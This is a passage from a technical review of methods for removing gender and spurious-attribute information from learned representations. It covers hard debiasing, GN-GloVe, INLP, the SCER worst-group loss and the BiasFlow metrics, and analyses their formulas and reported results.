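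For each word, they also counted how many of its nearest neighbours were originally male-biased, and correlated this count with the word's original bias. The table shows all the results, with ordinary GloVe vectors as the "before" condition for GN-GloVe.

| Test | Hard debiasing, before | Hard debiasing, after | GN-GloVe, before | GN-GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
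| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Neighbour correlation, whole vocabulary | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

The hard-debiased vectors had a projection of essentially zero, but a classifier could still recover the attribute from them about 89% of the time. It generalised to words it had not seen in training, so it wasn't just memorising a list.

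The tests use the most strongly biased words, so accuracy on the whole vocabulary would probably be lower. The clustering figures also depend on the implementation. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, repeated the clustering test with 500 words of each gender and got accuracies of 74.3% for hard-debiased word2vec, 62.1% for hard-debiased GloVe and 100% for GN-GloVe. The reserved gender coordinate in GN-GloVe vectors could make the task easy, but accuracy was still 99.7% without it.

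### Why the information survived

The labels in these tests nearly match the sign of the component that hard debiasing deletes, so the tests measure how well the rest of the vector predicts that component. The rest of the vector can predict it because the words' similarities to one another also encoded gender. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of "nurse", which after debiasing is no longer closer to explicitly female words but is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

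The algebra shows how little the projection changes these similarities. For two words w and x,

w · x = (w · g)(x · g) + w⊥ · x⊥,

where w⊥ and x⊥ are the parts at right angles to g. Neutralising removes only the first term. For two occupations with the average alignment of 0.08, that term is 0.0064, on a scale where identical words score 1. Even two words with alignments of 0.3 would lose only 0.09. In GN-GloVe, the main loss term J_G also works to preserve the similarities, because it fits the vectors to the same co-occurrence counts as before.

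Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed a form of this problem, which they called indirect bias. They defined a measure of how much of the similarity between two words is due to gender, and found that it was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". But the measure compares the similarity before and after removing g, so it is zero for any two words already orthogonal to g and could not have detected what Gonen and Goldberg found.

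It is debatable whether the remaining information should count as gender. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, a probe may succeed because the attribute correlates with something else the vectors encode. The words in a "male" cluster, for instance, may be close together because they relate to sport or engineering. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" are both male-biased but similar for good reasons. Removing every such similarity would damage the vectors.

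Gonen and Goldberg are concerned that a later system can use the correlation, whatever its origin. A résumé classifier, for instance, could learn from stereotyped words to favour men, without using "he" or "she".

### When a small projection may be enough

One reply is that some applications depend mainly on how neutral words relate to explicitly gendered ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's, though the pages are otherwise identical, because computing terms are closer to "John" than to "Mary". Making those terms equally close to both names would remove this unfairness, even if "programmer" stayed close to other male-biased words.

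Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, give this reply some theoretical support by proving that, under idealised conditions, subspace projection is equivalent to training on a corpus in which no neutral word is associated more strongly with one member of a chosen pair than with the other. The proof requires removing all the directions spanned by the pair differences from vectors that have not been scaled to length 1, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled the vectors first and removed only the first principal component. The guarantee also covers only the chosen pairs, because the direction from "man" to "woman" may differ from the direction from "policeman" to "policewoman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain the surviving clusters.

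The practical evidence comes mostly from coreference resolution, the task of deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. WinoBias, a test set for this task, pairs sentences whose pronoun matches the gender stereotype for an occupation with copies that use the opposite pronoun. The gap in F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) between the two halves shows how much a system relies on the stereotype. Zhao and colleagues trained the same system on different word vectors and found a gap of 30.2 points with GloVe, 20.5 with GN-GloVe and 15.7 with hard-debiased GloVe.

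Wang and colleagues measured both recoverability and reliance. They found that word frequency can distort the gender direction, so their method, Double-Hard Debias, removes a frequency-related component before applying hard debiasing. Unlike type 1 sentences, type 2 sentences contain grammatical cues to the right answer.

| Vectors | Clustering accuracy | Gap, type 1 | Gap, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
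| GloVe | 100% | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 62.1% | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| Double-Hard GloVe | 55.5% | 7.7 | 0.9 |

GN-GloVe more than halved the type 1 gap, even though clustering could still recover gender perfectly. A downstream system can therefore rely less on an attribute than before even when the attribute remains recoverable. It is less clear which method reduces the gap more. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller type 1 gap with hard debiasing than with GN-GloVe, and Wang and colleagues found the opposite, but in both papers each method lowered the gap by about a third or more.

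The evidence is weaker for other applications. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) compared scores on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) with the behaviour of trained systems. WEAT compares the average cosines between sets of words, for example between career or family words and male or female words. They found no correlation that held across tasks and languages. They did not test the projection methods, because they expected those methods to change WEAT scores without changing the systems' behaviour.

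Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the standard word lists caused WEAT's weak correlation with bias in applications, since a list about mathematics and art is a poor test of bias in occupations. They made 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias and computed WEAT with words from the application's test data. Its rank correlation with the WinoBias gap was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists.

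For hate speech detection, matching the words helped little, and the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that WinoBias, like WEAT, depends on links between particular words, whereas a hateful word does not always make a message hateful. A geometric measure can therefore track reliance closely in one application and fail in another. A value of zero also does not guarantee that the reliance is gone, since vectors with a WEAT score of zero still had a gap of about 10 points on WinoBias.

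### Removing more directions

Removing one direction may not be enough, so Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed increasing numbers of principal components of the pair differences from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. Removing the first component brought the average projection close to zero, and removing more barely changed it. WEAT scores changed slowly and irregularly, while the words' nearest neighbours changed more and more.

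Removing directions learned from labels removes more gender information than removing directions from hand-picked word pairs. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction of its weights from every vector, and repeats this on what remains. A linear classifier could still recover the bias label with 80.7% accuracy after they removed ten hand-picked gender directions from GloVe vectors, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP.

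One round is not enough, partly because a classifier's weights are a filter rather than a pattern, so removing their direction can leave part of the pattern in place. (LEACE, a later method, removes all linearly readable information in one step, though a network that is still training can re-encode it.)

After 35 rounds, a linear classifier predicted gender with 49.3% accuracy, and the overlap between k-means clusters and gender had fallen from 100% to 0.31%. The kind of nonlinear classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than guessing. But a small neural network still predicted gender correctly 85.0% of the time, so one nonlinear classifier's failure does not show that the information is gone.

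Much of the neighbour structure also survived. For professions, the correlation between original bias and biased neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. *Shielded Representations* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.598 for a nonlinear removal method on the same kind of vectors. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) found that removing linear information with INLP was not enough to prevent biased answers on a coreference test designed for less direct gender associations.

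## SCER: penalising a classifier's alignment with the spurious direction

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces SCER, which trains a network with GroupDRO and adds two terms to the loss. One is meant to reduce the alignment of the classifier head's weights with the spurious direction, and the other to increase their alignment with the core direction. The penalty therefore depends on the classifier, whereas the debiasing methods for word embeddings changed the vectors without reference to any classifier that would later use them.

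### The loss and the training step

SCER needs a class label and an attribute label for every training example. Its two directions are the within-class estimates described earlier, except that SCER takes absolute values before averaging. With μ(y, a) as the mean embedding of the group with class y and attribute a, they are:

Δ_spur = average over y of |μ(y, a₁) − μ(y, a₂)|

Δ_core = average over a of |μ(y₁, a) − μ(y₂, a)|

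The bars apply to each coordinate separately, so both results are still vectors.

The head has a weight vector w_j for each of the m classes and predicts the class with the highest score. Its alignment with a direction Δ is

cor(w, Δ) = (1/m) Σ_j (w_j · Δ) / (‖w_j‖_Σ · ‖Δ‖_Σ),

where ‖·‖_Σ is the Σ-norm defined earlier, with Σ the covariance matrix of the embeddings. Park and colleagues multiply each alignment by the Σ-norm of the direction, which they call its magnitude:

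L_spur = cor(w, Δ_spur) · ‖Δ_spur‖_Σ

L_core = cor(w, Δ_core) · ‖Δ_core‖_Σ

The full loss is

L = L_DRO + λ_spur · L_spur − λ_core · L_core,

where L_DRO is the GroupDRO loss. Both λ's are 1 by default, and the tuning procedure searches between 0 and 1.

A training step runs as follows.

1. Compute the embeddings and the average classification loss of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η · loss), with η = 0.01 by default, rescale the weights, and combine the group losses into L_DRO.
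3. Compute Σ from the embeddings and the two directions from the group means.
4. Compute L_spur and L_core with the current head weights.
5. Update the backbone and the head together by gradient descent on L.

A training step with SCER takes 0.099 seconds, compared with 0.092 for GroupDRO and 0.065 for ERM. SCER never inverts Σ, so it avoids the main difficulty with whitening. Small groups are a more serious problem if the means come from a single batch. At the default batch size for image networks, 108, a randomly drawn Waterbirds batch has on average 1.3 waterbirds over land, and 28% of batches have none.

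### A formula for worst-group error

The two extra terms come from a formula for the errors of a linear head. Park and colleagues take the underlying model from *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which uses it to analyse LISA, a method that trains on blends of examples from different groups. In this model, the embeddings in each group are Gaussian, with the same covariance Σ in every group, and changing the attribute moves the mean by the same vector in both classes.

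Let y and a each be +1 or −1, and let Δ_core and Δ_spur be signed differences, without the absolute values. The group means are then

μ(y, a) = m + ½ y Δ_core + ½ a Δ_spur,

where m is now the centre of the four means. Suppose the head has a single weight vector w and predicts the sign of w · (z − m). Within a group, this score is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖w‖_Σ and mean

½ (y w · Δ_core + a w · Δ_spur).

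The head makes an error when the score and y have opposite signs. Write

C = w · Δ_core / ‖w‖_Σ and S = w · Δ_spur / ‖w‖_Σ

for the distances that the class and the attribute move the score, in standard deviations. The error is Φ(−(C + S)/2) in the groups where class and attribute agree and Φ((S − C)/2) in the groups where they conflict, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The worst-group error is therefore

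E = Φ((|S| − C)/2).

Park and colleagues write ±S instead of |S|. The sign is plus when S is positive, as it usually is after ERM on correlated data, and the rare groups then do worst. The sign is minus when S is negative, and the common groups then do worst.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, Δ_core is (2, 0) and Δ_spur is (0, 2). For the ERM head (1, 2.05), dividing its dot products with these vectors by the score's standard deviation of 1.43 gives C = 1.40 and S = 2.86. The formula then gives E = Φ(0.73), or about 0.77, the same error as before.

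Park and colleagues also derive the head that ERM would learn if class and attribute agreed in every training example. Its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹(Δ_core + Δ_spur), which is (1, 4) in the example, and its worst-group error is 91%.

The error formula holds for any linear head with its threshold at the centre, however strong the correlation. The formula alone does not show that a penalty will help, because GroupDRO already minimises the worst group's loss, which in this model depends on the same S and C. A penalty can help when training loss predicts test error poorly. For example, if a network has memorised the 56 waterbirds over land, their training loss is close to zero and GroupDRO has little left to correct. L_spur can still have a gradient then, although it depends on the embeddings of the same 56 images.

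### From the formula to the loss

The theorem covers a simpler quantity than the one SCER penalises, and some of the differences matter.

**Normalisation.** The measure cor has an ordinary inner product in the numerator and Σ-norms in the denominator, so it can exceed 1 and is not a correlation, despite its name. In the example, the ERM head has a cor of 2.86 with the spurious direction and 0.70 with the core direction.

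This does not affect the loss, because the Σ-norm of the direction cancels when cor is multiplied by the magnitude. The product is the average of w_j · Δ / ‖w_j‖_Σ, which is S or C when there is one weight vector. With signed differences, the product does not depend on the embedding's coordinates, although each factor does.

The split into alignment and magnitude is harder to interpret, because the Σ-norm multiplies by the noise variance where a measure of separation should divide by it. In the example, the attribute is easier to read from the embedding because its coordinate has less noise, yet it has the smaller norm, with ‖Δ_spur‖_Σ equal to 1 and ‖Δ_core‖_Σ equal to 2.

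Yao and colleagues use a normalisation that avoids this. They define

ξ = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ̃ / √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ · Δ̃ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ̃),

where Δ is the core direction and Δ̃ is the pooled class direction. This is a whitened cosine, so it lies between −1 and 1, and a small value indicates a strong spurious correlation. The same approach works for a head if we divide w · Δ by ‖w‖_Σ and √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ). In the example, the alignments become 0.72 with the spurious direction and 0.70 with the core direction, and the magnitudes become 4 and 2. The head aligns about equally with both directions, but the attribute is twice as well separated. That is a more accurate description of why the head fails.

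In the theorem, Σ is the covariance within a group. SCER's algorithm computes Σ over all the embeddings, so it also includes the differences between groups. With this larger covariance, the formula gives a worst-group error of 62% for the ERM head in the example, instead of the true 77%.

The error formula contains |S|, but the loss contains the signed value S. Once the head stops using the attribute, training can therefore lower the loss further by making the head use the attribute in reverse, so that a water background counts as evidence for a landbird. The table shows L_spur and L_core for four heads on the same embedding, using a single weight vector and the within-group covariance.

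| Head | L_spur | L_core | L_spur − L_core | Error where class and attribute agree | Error where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2.05) | 2.86 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 1.7% | 77% |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 16% | 16% |
| (1, −2.05) | −2.86 | 1.40 | −4.26 | 77% | 1.7% |
| (1, −4) | −3.58 | 0.89 | −4.47 | 91% | 1.3% |

The head (1, 0) has the lowest worst-group error, but the penalty is lower for both of the heads below it. With equal λ's, the penalty is lowest for weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(Δ_core − Δ_spur), which is (1, −4). This head is the mirror image of the one ERM would learn under perfect correlation, and it fails on the common groups instead of the rare ones. When S is negative, moving the backgrounds further apart in the embedding also lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

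The GroupDRO term works against this overshoot, because it gives more weight to the common groups as their loss rises. Whether it is strong enough depends on λ_spur. If we start from the head (1, 0), scaled to minimise logistic loss, and reduce its second weight slightly, the worst-group loss rises at a rate of about 0.45 while the penalty falls at a rate of 2λ_spur. In this example, any λ_spur above about 0.23 pushes the second weight below zero. Tuning on worst-group accuracy should reject settings that do much damage, but penalising |S| or S² is safer. Park and colleagues also conclude from their multiclass analysis that the absolute alignment should be small, although their loss does not use the absolute value.

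The proof for two classes uses one weight vector, but SCER's loss averages over two, w₁ and w₂. The predictions depend only on the difference w₁ − w₂. If w₂ = −w₁, the two contributions to the average cancel, so L_spur and L_core are both zero for any w₁. The ERM head from the example, written with weights (1, 2.05) and (−1, −2.05), would have no penalty despite its 77% error.

Two-class heads tend towards this mirrored form because cross-entropy training changes the two weight vectors by equal and opposite amounts. For an exactly mirrored head, the penalty gives the backbone no gradient and pushes both weight vectors in the same direction, so their difference does not change. The penalty can then affect predictions only indirectly, once the two vectors are no longer mirrored. The theorem for more than two classes uses the differences w_i − w_j, and using them in the penalty would avoid the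 problem.

The cancellation may also make the signed penalty less dangerous than the table suggests. If the implementation follows the printed formula, L_spur probably affects a two-class head much less than it affects a single weight vector, and the theorem does not describe that effect well.

Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation described earlier, which occurs when the attribute moves the two classes in opposite directions. It also removes the need to decide which attribute value comes first, a choice that would be arbitrary when there are many values.

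The drawback is that the result may point in a completely different direction. Suppose changing the background moves every embedding by (1, −1). SCER would record the spurious direction as (1, 1). The output of a head with weights (1, 1) would not change with the background, since the inner product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is zero, but its measured alignment would be high. Measured alignment would be zero for a head with weights (1, −1), even though its output depends strongly on the background. The example above avoids this problem only because its mean differences have no negative coordinates. The last-layer embeddings of a ResNet are non-negative, but the differences between their means can have either sign.

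### Worst-group accuracy

Park and colleagues tested SCER on six datasets. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MetaShift, in which cats mostly appear indoors and dogs outdoors, and ColorMNIST, which has red and green handwritten digits in two classes. The other two datasets are text. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and mentions of demographic groups are the spurious attribute. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and negation words correlate with contradiction.

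The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of the datasets, averaged over three runs. PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data. ElRep penalises the size of the embeddings.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | LISA | PDE | ElRep | DFR | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 78.6% | 88.7% | 90.3% | 88.8% | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 89.0% | 86.3% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
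| MetaShift | 82.6% | 85.6% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 72.1% | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 70.6% | 73.7% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 69.6% | 74.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 76.0% | 73.3% | 65.8% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 76.8% |

SCER has the highest accuracy or ties for it on all five datasets, but its leads are small. On Waterbirds it leads PDE, the next best method in the paper's main comparison, by 0.9 points, and DFR, which appears in the appendix, by only 0.2. On CelebA it ties with ElRep but varies less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.1 against 1.0). On CivilComments its lead over LISA is 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

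The GroupDRO figure for Waterbirds is unusually low. Park and colleagues took it from an earlier benchmark by Yang and colleagues, whose training protocol they follow. Kirichenko and colleagues reported 91.4% for GroupDRO, and *SAGE* (2026) lists 89.9% for GroupDRO and 92.9% for DFR. SCER's 91.2% is below that DFR result. Comparisons across papers cannot establish a ranking, but these show that most of SCER's 12.6-point lead over GroupDRO depends on which GroupDRO result is used as the baseline.

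A better comparison uses GroupDRO with early stopping, which limits memorisation. Park and colleagues trained SCER in the setting of Izmailov and colleagues and compared it with the GroupDRO results published there. SCER reached 91.7% against 90.7% on Waterbirds, 91.9% against 90.6% on CelebA, and 82.9% against 80.4% on a four-group version of CivilComments. On MultiNLI the gain was 4.4 points, compared with 0.8 in the table above. SCER did better on all four datasets, but the size of the gain depends on the training setup as well as the penalty.

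### Very small and missing groups

The differences are larger on ColorMNIST, where experimenters can set the correlation between color and class. The test set reverses the usual correlation. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that recognized every digit correctly would score about 75%.

| Method | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | One group absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 7.8% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
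| GroupDRO | 73.1% | 72.7% | 70.7% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| LISA | 73.2% | 72.9% | 71.4% | 10.2% | 13.5% |
| PDE | 72.9% | 70.2% | 70.0% | 47.5% | 8.3% |
| SCER | 73.6% | 73.0% | 72.8% | 56.0% | 59.6% |

The percentages at the top give the share of training images whose color is the usual one for their class. Up to 90%, GroupDRO, LISA and SCER are all within about two and a half points of the ceiling, so there is little room for a penalty to help. At 99%, where each rare group has only about 150 of the 30,000 training images, SCER's worst-group accuracy is 17 points above GroupDRO's and 8.5 above PDE's. However, PDE's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.9.

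In the last column, the training set has no images of one class in one of the colors. GroupDRO cannot give weight to a group with no examples, and LISA has none to blend. A direction-based method has an advantage because the other class still appears in both colors, with 3,000 and 11,751 images. It can measure the change in mean embedding between colors in that class and apply it to the class with the missing color, provided that color affects both classes similarly. This would explain why SCER did slightly better with a missing group than at 99%, where every estimate of the color direction depends on about 150 images. Park and colleagues attribute the result more generally to regularising the embedding directly.

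They also tested SCER without true attribute labels, using groups inferred by an existing method, EIIL. When the inferred groups matched the true ones more than 95% of the time, average test accuracy was 72.6% with SCER and 68.2% with GroupDRO. The standard deviations were 5.5 and 7.0, so this is weak evidence that SCER does better. When the match fell to about 70%, accuracy was 65.1% with SCER and 54.6% with GroupDRO. An average over a mislabelled group still contains some of the true difference between colors, which may be why SCER's accuracy fell less.

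### Which term helps

Park and colleagues removed each of the two terms separately on ColorMNIST at 95% correlation and on CelebA. The last row gives the range over the settings they tried that kept both terms.

| Loss | ColorMNIST, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO only | 70.7% | 89.0% |
| GroupDRO and L_spur | 71.6% | 91.1% |
| GroupDRO and L_core | 71.6% | 91.0% |
| GroupDRO and both | 71.6–72.8% | 90.7–91.4% |

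On ColorMNIST, each term alone adds 0.9 points, and the best combination adds 2.1. On CelebA, either term alone gives nearly the full improvement, and some combinations do slightly worse than a single term. Training with only L_core reaches 91.0% without penalising alignment with the spurious direction, so most of the gain on CelebA does not require the spurious penalty. L_core could still reduce reliance on the attribute indirectly, because its denominator is the standard deviation of the score, which in SCER's algorithm includes variation caused by the attribute.

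The CelebA baseline is also the GroupDRO result from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, with the same mean and standard deviation, so some of the two-point gain could come from differences between the two sets of experiments. Park and colleagues ran the ColorMNIST baseline themselves, which avoids this problem.

They also replaced the Σ-norm in the alignment formula with the Euclidean length. On ColorMNIST at 95%, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.8% to 70.0%, slightly below the 70.7% that GroupDRO reached with no penalty. They say the Σ-norm captures the covariance of the features and makes the measure independent of scale.

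The algebra suggests a more specific reason. Replacing the Σ-norm with the Euclidean length throughout changes only the length of the head's weights, because the length of the direction still cancels. Dividing by the Euclidean length of w_j lets L_core grow without limit if the network makes all its embeddings larger. Dividing by ‖w_j‖_Σ prevents this, because larger embeddings also increase the standard deviation of the score. The experiment supports the choice of norm for the head, but it provides little evidence about the Σ-norm as a measure of a direction's magnitude.

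### Alignment and errors

To check whether the loss terms track the model's errors, Park and colleagues plotted them against worst-group accuracy. Accuracy correlated negatively with L_spur and positively with L_core. They also plotted the alignments and magnitudes separately.

This agrees with the theorem and is a useful check that the quantities remain relevant in a deep network, where the embeddings are not exactly Gaussian. It is weaker evidence that L_spur could diagnose a shortcut in a model trained some other way. If the points include models trained with the penalty, both L_spur and accuracy may vary because λ varies, so the correlation would not show that one causes the other. The problem with the Σ-norm also affects the separate plots of magnitude, where it can make a noisy direction look more important than a clear one.

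A stronger test would keep the backbone fixed, replace the head, and check whether L_spur falls as the worst-group error falls. The two-dimensional example suggests that S would fall with the error as long as S stays positive. When S is negative, a lower S means more errors.

The effect on the representation is less clear. In two-dimensional t-SNE maps, which try to keep similar points close together, the Waterbirds embeddings from ERM and GroupDRO clustered by background, while those from SCER clustered by class. In heat maps, SCER responded mainly to the bird, whereas ERM responded to the background. Park and colleagues take these results as evidence that SCER restructures the embedding space and makes the representation independent of the background.

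Neither kind of picture can establish that the embedding is independent of the background. Background information could remain as a smaller variation inside each class cluster, and a probe might recover it easily. The loss does not require removing it either, since S is zero for any head orthogonal to the spurious direction.

Yao and colleagues ran a related test for LISA. They trained a logistic regression to predict the background from the output scores of Waterbirds models. The regression's accuracy was 95.0% for ERM and 90.3% for LISA, while LISA raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 89.2%. Part of the 90.3% may reflect the correlation between bird and background in the data. Even so, LISA made far fewer errors on the rare groups although the background remained almost as predictable from its scores.

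## BiasFlow: the cosine between class and attribute centroids

BiasFlow, a toolkit that Deng and colleagues released in October 2026, is based on the squared cosine between the direction that separates the classes and the direction that separates the attribute values. Unlike SCER's penalty, which depends on both the embeddings and the classifier's weights, this measure does not use the classifier. Deng and colleagues measured this cosine for six training methods and also tried it as a penalty, alongside two alternatives.

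The six methods are ERM, JTT, GroupDRO, DFR, Learning from Failure (LfF) and DebiAN. LfF and DebiAN need no attribute labels. LfF trains one network to be biased and a second with more weight on the examples the first gets wrong. DebiAN alternates between training a network to detect biases and training a classifier to avoid them.

### The three measures

The mean embedding of a set of examples is also called its centroid. Let d_class be the centroid of one class minus the centroid of the other, and d_attr the same difference between the two attribute values. For two classes, BiasFlow's main measure is

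IBMI = (d_class · d_attr)² / (‖d_class‖² · ‖d_attr‖²).

Both directions are pooled, so IBMI has the class-composition problem described earlier. Deng and colleagues caution that a backbone with a low IBMI may still encode the attribute, and that one with a high IBMI may not depend on it.

The within-class version avoids the effect of class composition:

W-IBMI = (1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, 1) − μ(c, 0)‖² / d,

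where C is the number of classes, μ(c, a) is the centroid of the group with class c and attribute a, and d is the number of coordinates in the embedding. Despite the name, this is a squared distance and not a cosine. Its value changes with the scale of the embedding, so Deng and colleagues warn against using it to rank different network designs. It also compares only means, so a value of zero does not establish that the attribute is gone.

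AblGap, the third measure, does involve the classifier. It removes the component of every embedding along the attribute direction, leaves the head unchanged, and records how much accuracy changes in each attribute group. AblGap is the absolute difference between the two changes. A large value can mean that the head relied on the attribute, so removing it lowers accuracy, or that the attribute interfered with the head, so removing it raises accuracy. Deng and colleagues report an AblGap of 55.5 points for JTT on CelebA, where JTT's worst-group accuracy is a respectable 81.1%. They say that the figure cannot distinguish between these two cases because it has no sign.

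Class composition also distorts this test. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the head (1, 0) ignores the attribute and is right 84% of the time in every group. Projecting out the pooled attribute direction (0.9, 1) effectively replaces this head with one proportional to (1, −0.9), which uses the attribute in reverse. Accuracy then falls to 54% in the groups where class and attribute agree and rises to 96% where they conflict, even though the original head did not use the attribute.

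Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved a similar result for probe directions in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. If class and attribute are correlated, a probe for the attribute can give weight to class features even when the attribute's own features would predict it perfectly. Projecting out the probe's direction can then make a fair classifier unfair. They conclude that a drop in accuracy after such a projection is not evidence that the classifier was using the attribute.

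Other projections are designed to preserve class information. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) removes a set of attribute directions and puts back a neutral value along them, while *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses a projection that leaves the covariance between embedding and class label unchanged. The second approach would not help in the two-dimensional example. Removing the pooled direction leaves only one direction, so the head would make the same predictions after either projection.

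### IBMI and worst-group accuracy

If IBMI tracks reliance on the shortcut, methods with a lower IBMI should have higher worst-group accuracy. The table lists both, along with W-IBMI. The CelebA results are for ResNet-18 and the Waterbirds results for ResNet-50, all averaged over three runs. Deng and colleagues do not report correlations, so the rank correlations with worst-group accuracy in the last row were calculated for this report, from six points each.

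| Method | CelebA: IBMI | W-IBMI | Worst group | Waterbirds: IBMI | W-IBMI | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.404 | 0.090 | 43.9% | 0.357 | 0.027 | 79.0% |
| LfF | 0.681 | 0.298 | 58.7% | 0.650 | 0.158 | 79.4% |
| JTT | 0.609 | 0.037 | 81.1% | 0.060 | 0.013 | 80.8% |
| DFR | 0.502 | 0.063 | 80.6% | 0.331 | 0.026 | 91.3% |
| DebiAN | 0.513 | 0.154 | 64.4% | 0.597 | 0.116 | 80.1% |
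| GroupDRO | 0.466 | 0.074 | 86.3% | 0.329 | 0.024 | 88.8% |
| Rank correlation | 0.03 | −0.66 | | −0.60 | −0.60 | |

On CelebA, the correlation between IBMI and worst-group accuracy is about zero. ERM has the lowest IBMI of the six methods and also the lowest worst-group accuracy, while GroupDRO's IBMI is slightly higher and its worst-group accuracy is almost twice as high. With ResNet-50 on the same dataset, the correlation is again about zero.

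The correlation on Waterbirds has the expected sign, but six unrelated pairs of numbers would give a correlation at least this far from zero about a quarter of the time. JTT has by far the lowest IBMI on Waterbirds but is less than two points more accurate than ERM. W-IBMI does better than IBMI on CelebA with ResNet-18, but with ResNet-50 its correlation is only −0.20.

A measure that leaves out the head also does not reflect the benefit of DFR. With ResNet-50 on CelebA, ERM and DFR both have an IBMI of 0.559, but worst-group accuracy is 49.1% with ERM and 81.3% with DFR.

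IBMI also varies between backbones that should be alike. DFR starts from ordinary ERM training, but with ResNet-18 on CelebA its backbone has an IBMI of 0.502, while the ERM model has 0.404. Deng and colleagues trained the two separately and do not attribute the difference to the new head. This difference of 0.098 is larger than that between ERM and GroupDRO, so a small difference in IBMI is weak evidence that two methods differ, even when repeated runs of one method agree closely.

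### Why IBMI can rise as the attribute disappears

Deng and colleagues tracked both measures while training an ERM model on CelebA with a penalty on W-IBMI. W-IBMI fell as intended, but IBMI rose towards 1.

The pooled cosine did the same in the earlier two-dimensional example, and the group sizes show how it can happen on CelebA. Let u be the average change in the embedding from non-blond to blond, and v the average change from man to woman. Suppose that u is the same for both sexes and v is the same for both hair colors. Women make up 94% of the blond people in the training set and 52% of the others. Blond people make up 24% of the women and 2% of the men. The two pooled directions are therefore

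d_class = u + 0.43v and d_attr = v + 0.22u.

If u and v are at right angles, shrinking v has the following effect.

| Length of v relative to u | W-IBMI relative to first row | IBMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0% | 1 |

As v shrinks, d_attr turns towards u, the class direction. In the actual experiment, the penalty reduced W-IBMI from 0.090 to 0.001. If u kept its length, that would correspond to a row near the bottom of this table.

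### Cosine, variance and centroid penalties

Deng and colleagues compared three penalties on CelebA, each added to the ordinary training loss. One is IBMI itself. Another is the share of the embedding's variance that lies along the pooled attribute direction g, a unit vector:

L_var = Var(z · g) / Var_total(z).

The third version has the same formula as W-IBMI, so it penalises the distance between the two attribute centroids inside each class. The paper recommends this version and calls it BiasFlow Regularization (BFR). All three versions need an attribute label for every training example. The table shows worst-group accuracy from a single run of each combination.

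| Penalty | ERM | LfF | JTT | DFR | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 50.9% | 75.7% | 79.6% | 66.5% |
| Squared cosine | 37.8% | 62.8% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 66.1% |
| Variance | 39.5% | 40.0% | 0.6% | 38.3% | 46.7% |
| Within-class centroids | 61.1% | 82.8% | 78.8% | 81.1% | 77.2% |

The squared-cosine penalty barely changed ERM's result. *ExMap* (2024) counts 180 blond men in the CelebA test set, so the difference between 38.3% and 37.8% is a single photograph. Only LfF improved by more than about a point.

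Deng and colleagues explain that the penalty makes two pooled directions orthogonal but does not remove the differences between men and women within each class. A head trained on biased data can still use those differences.

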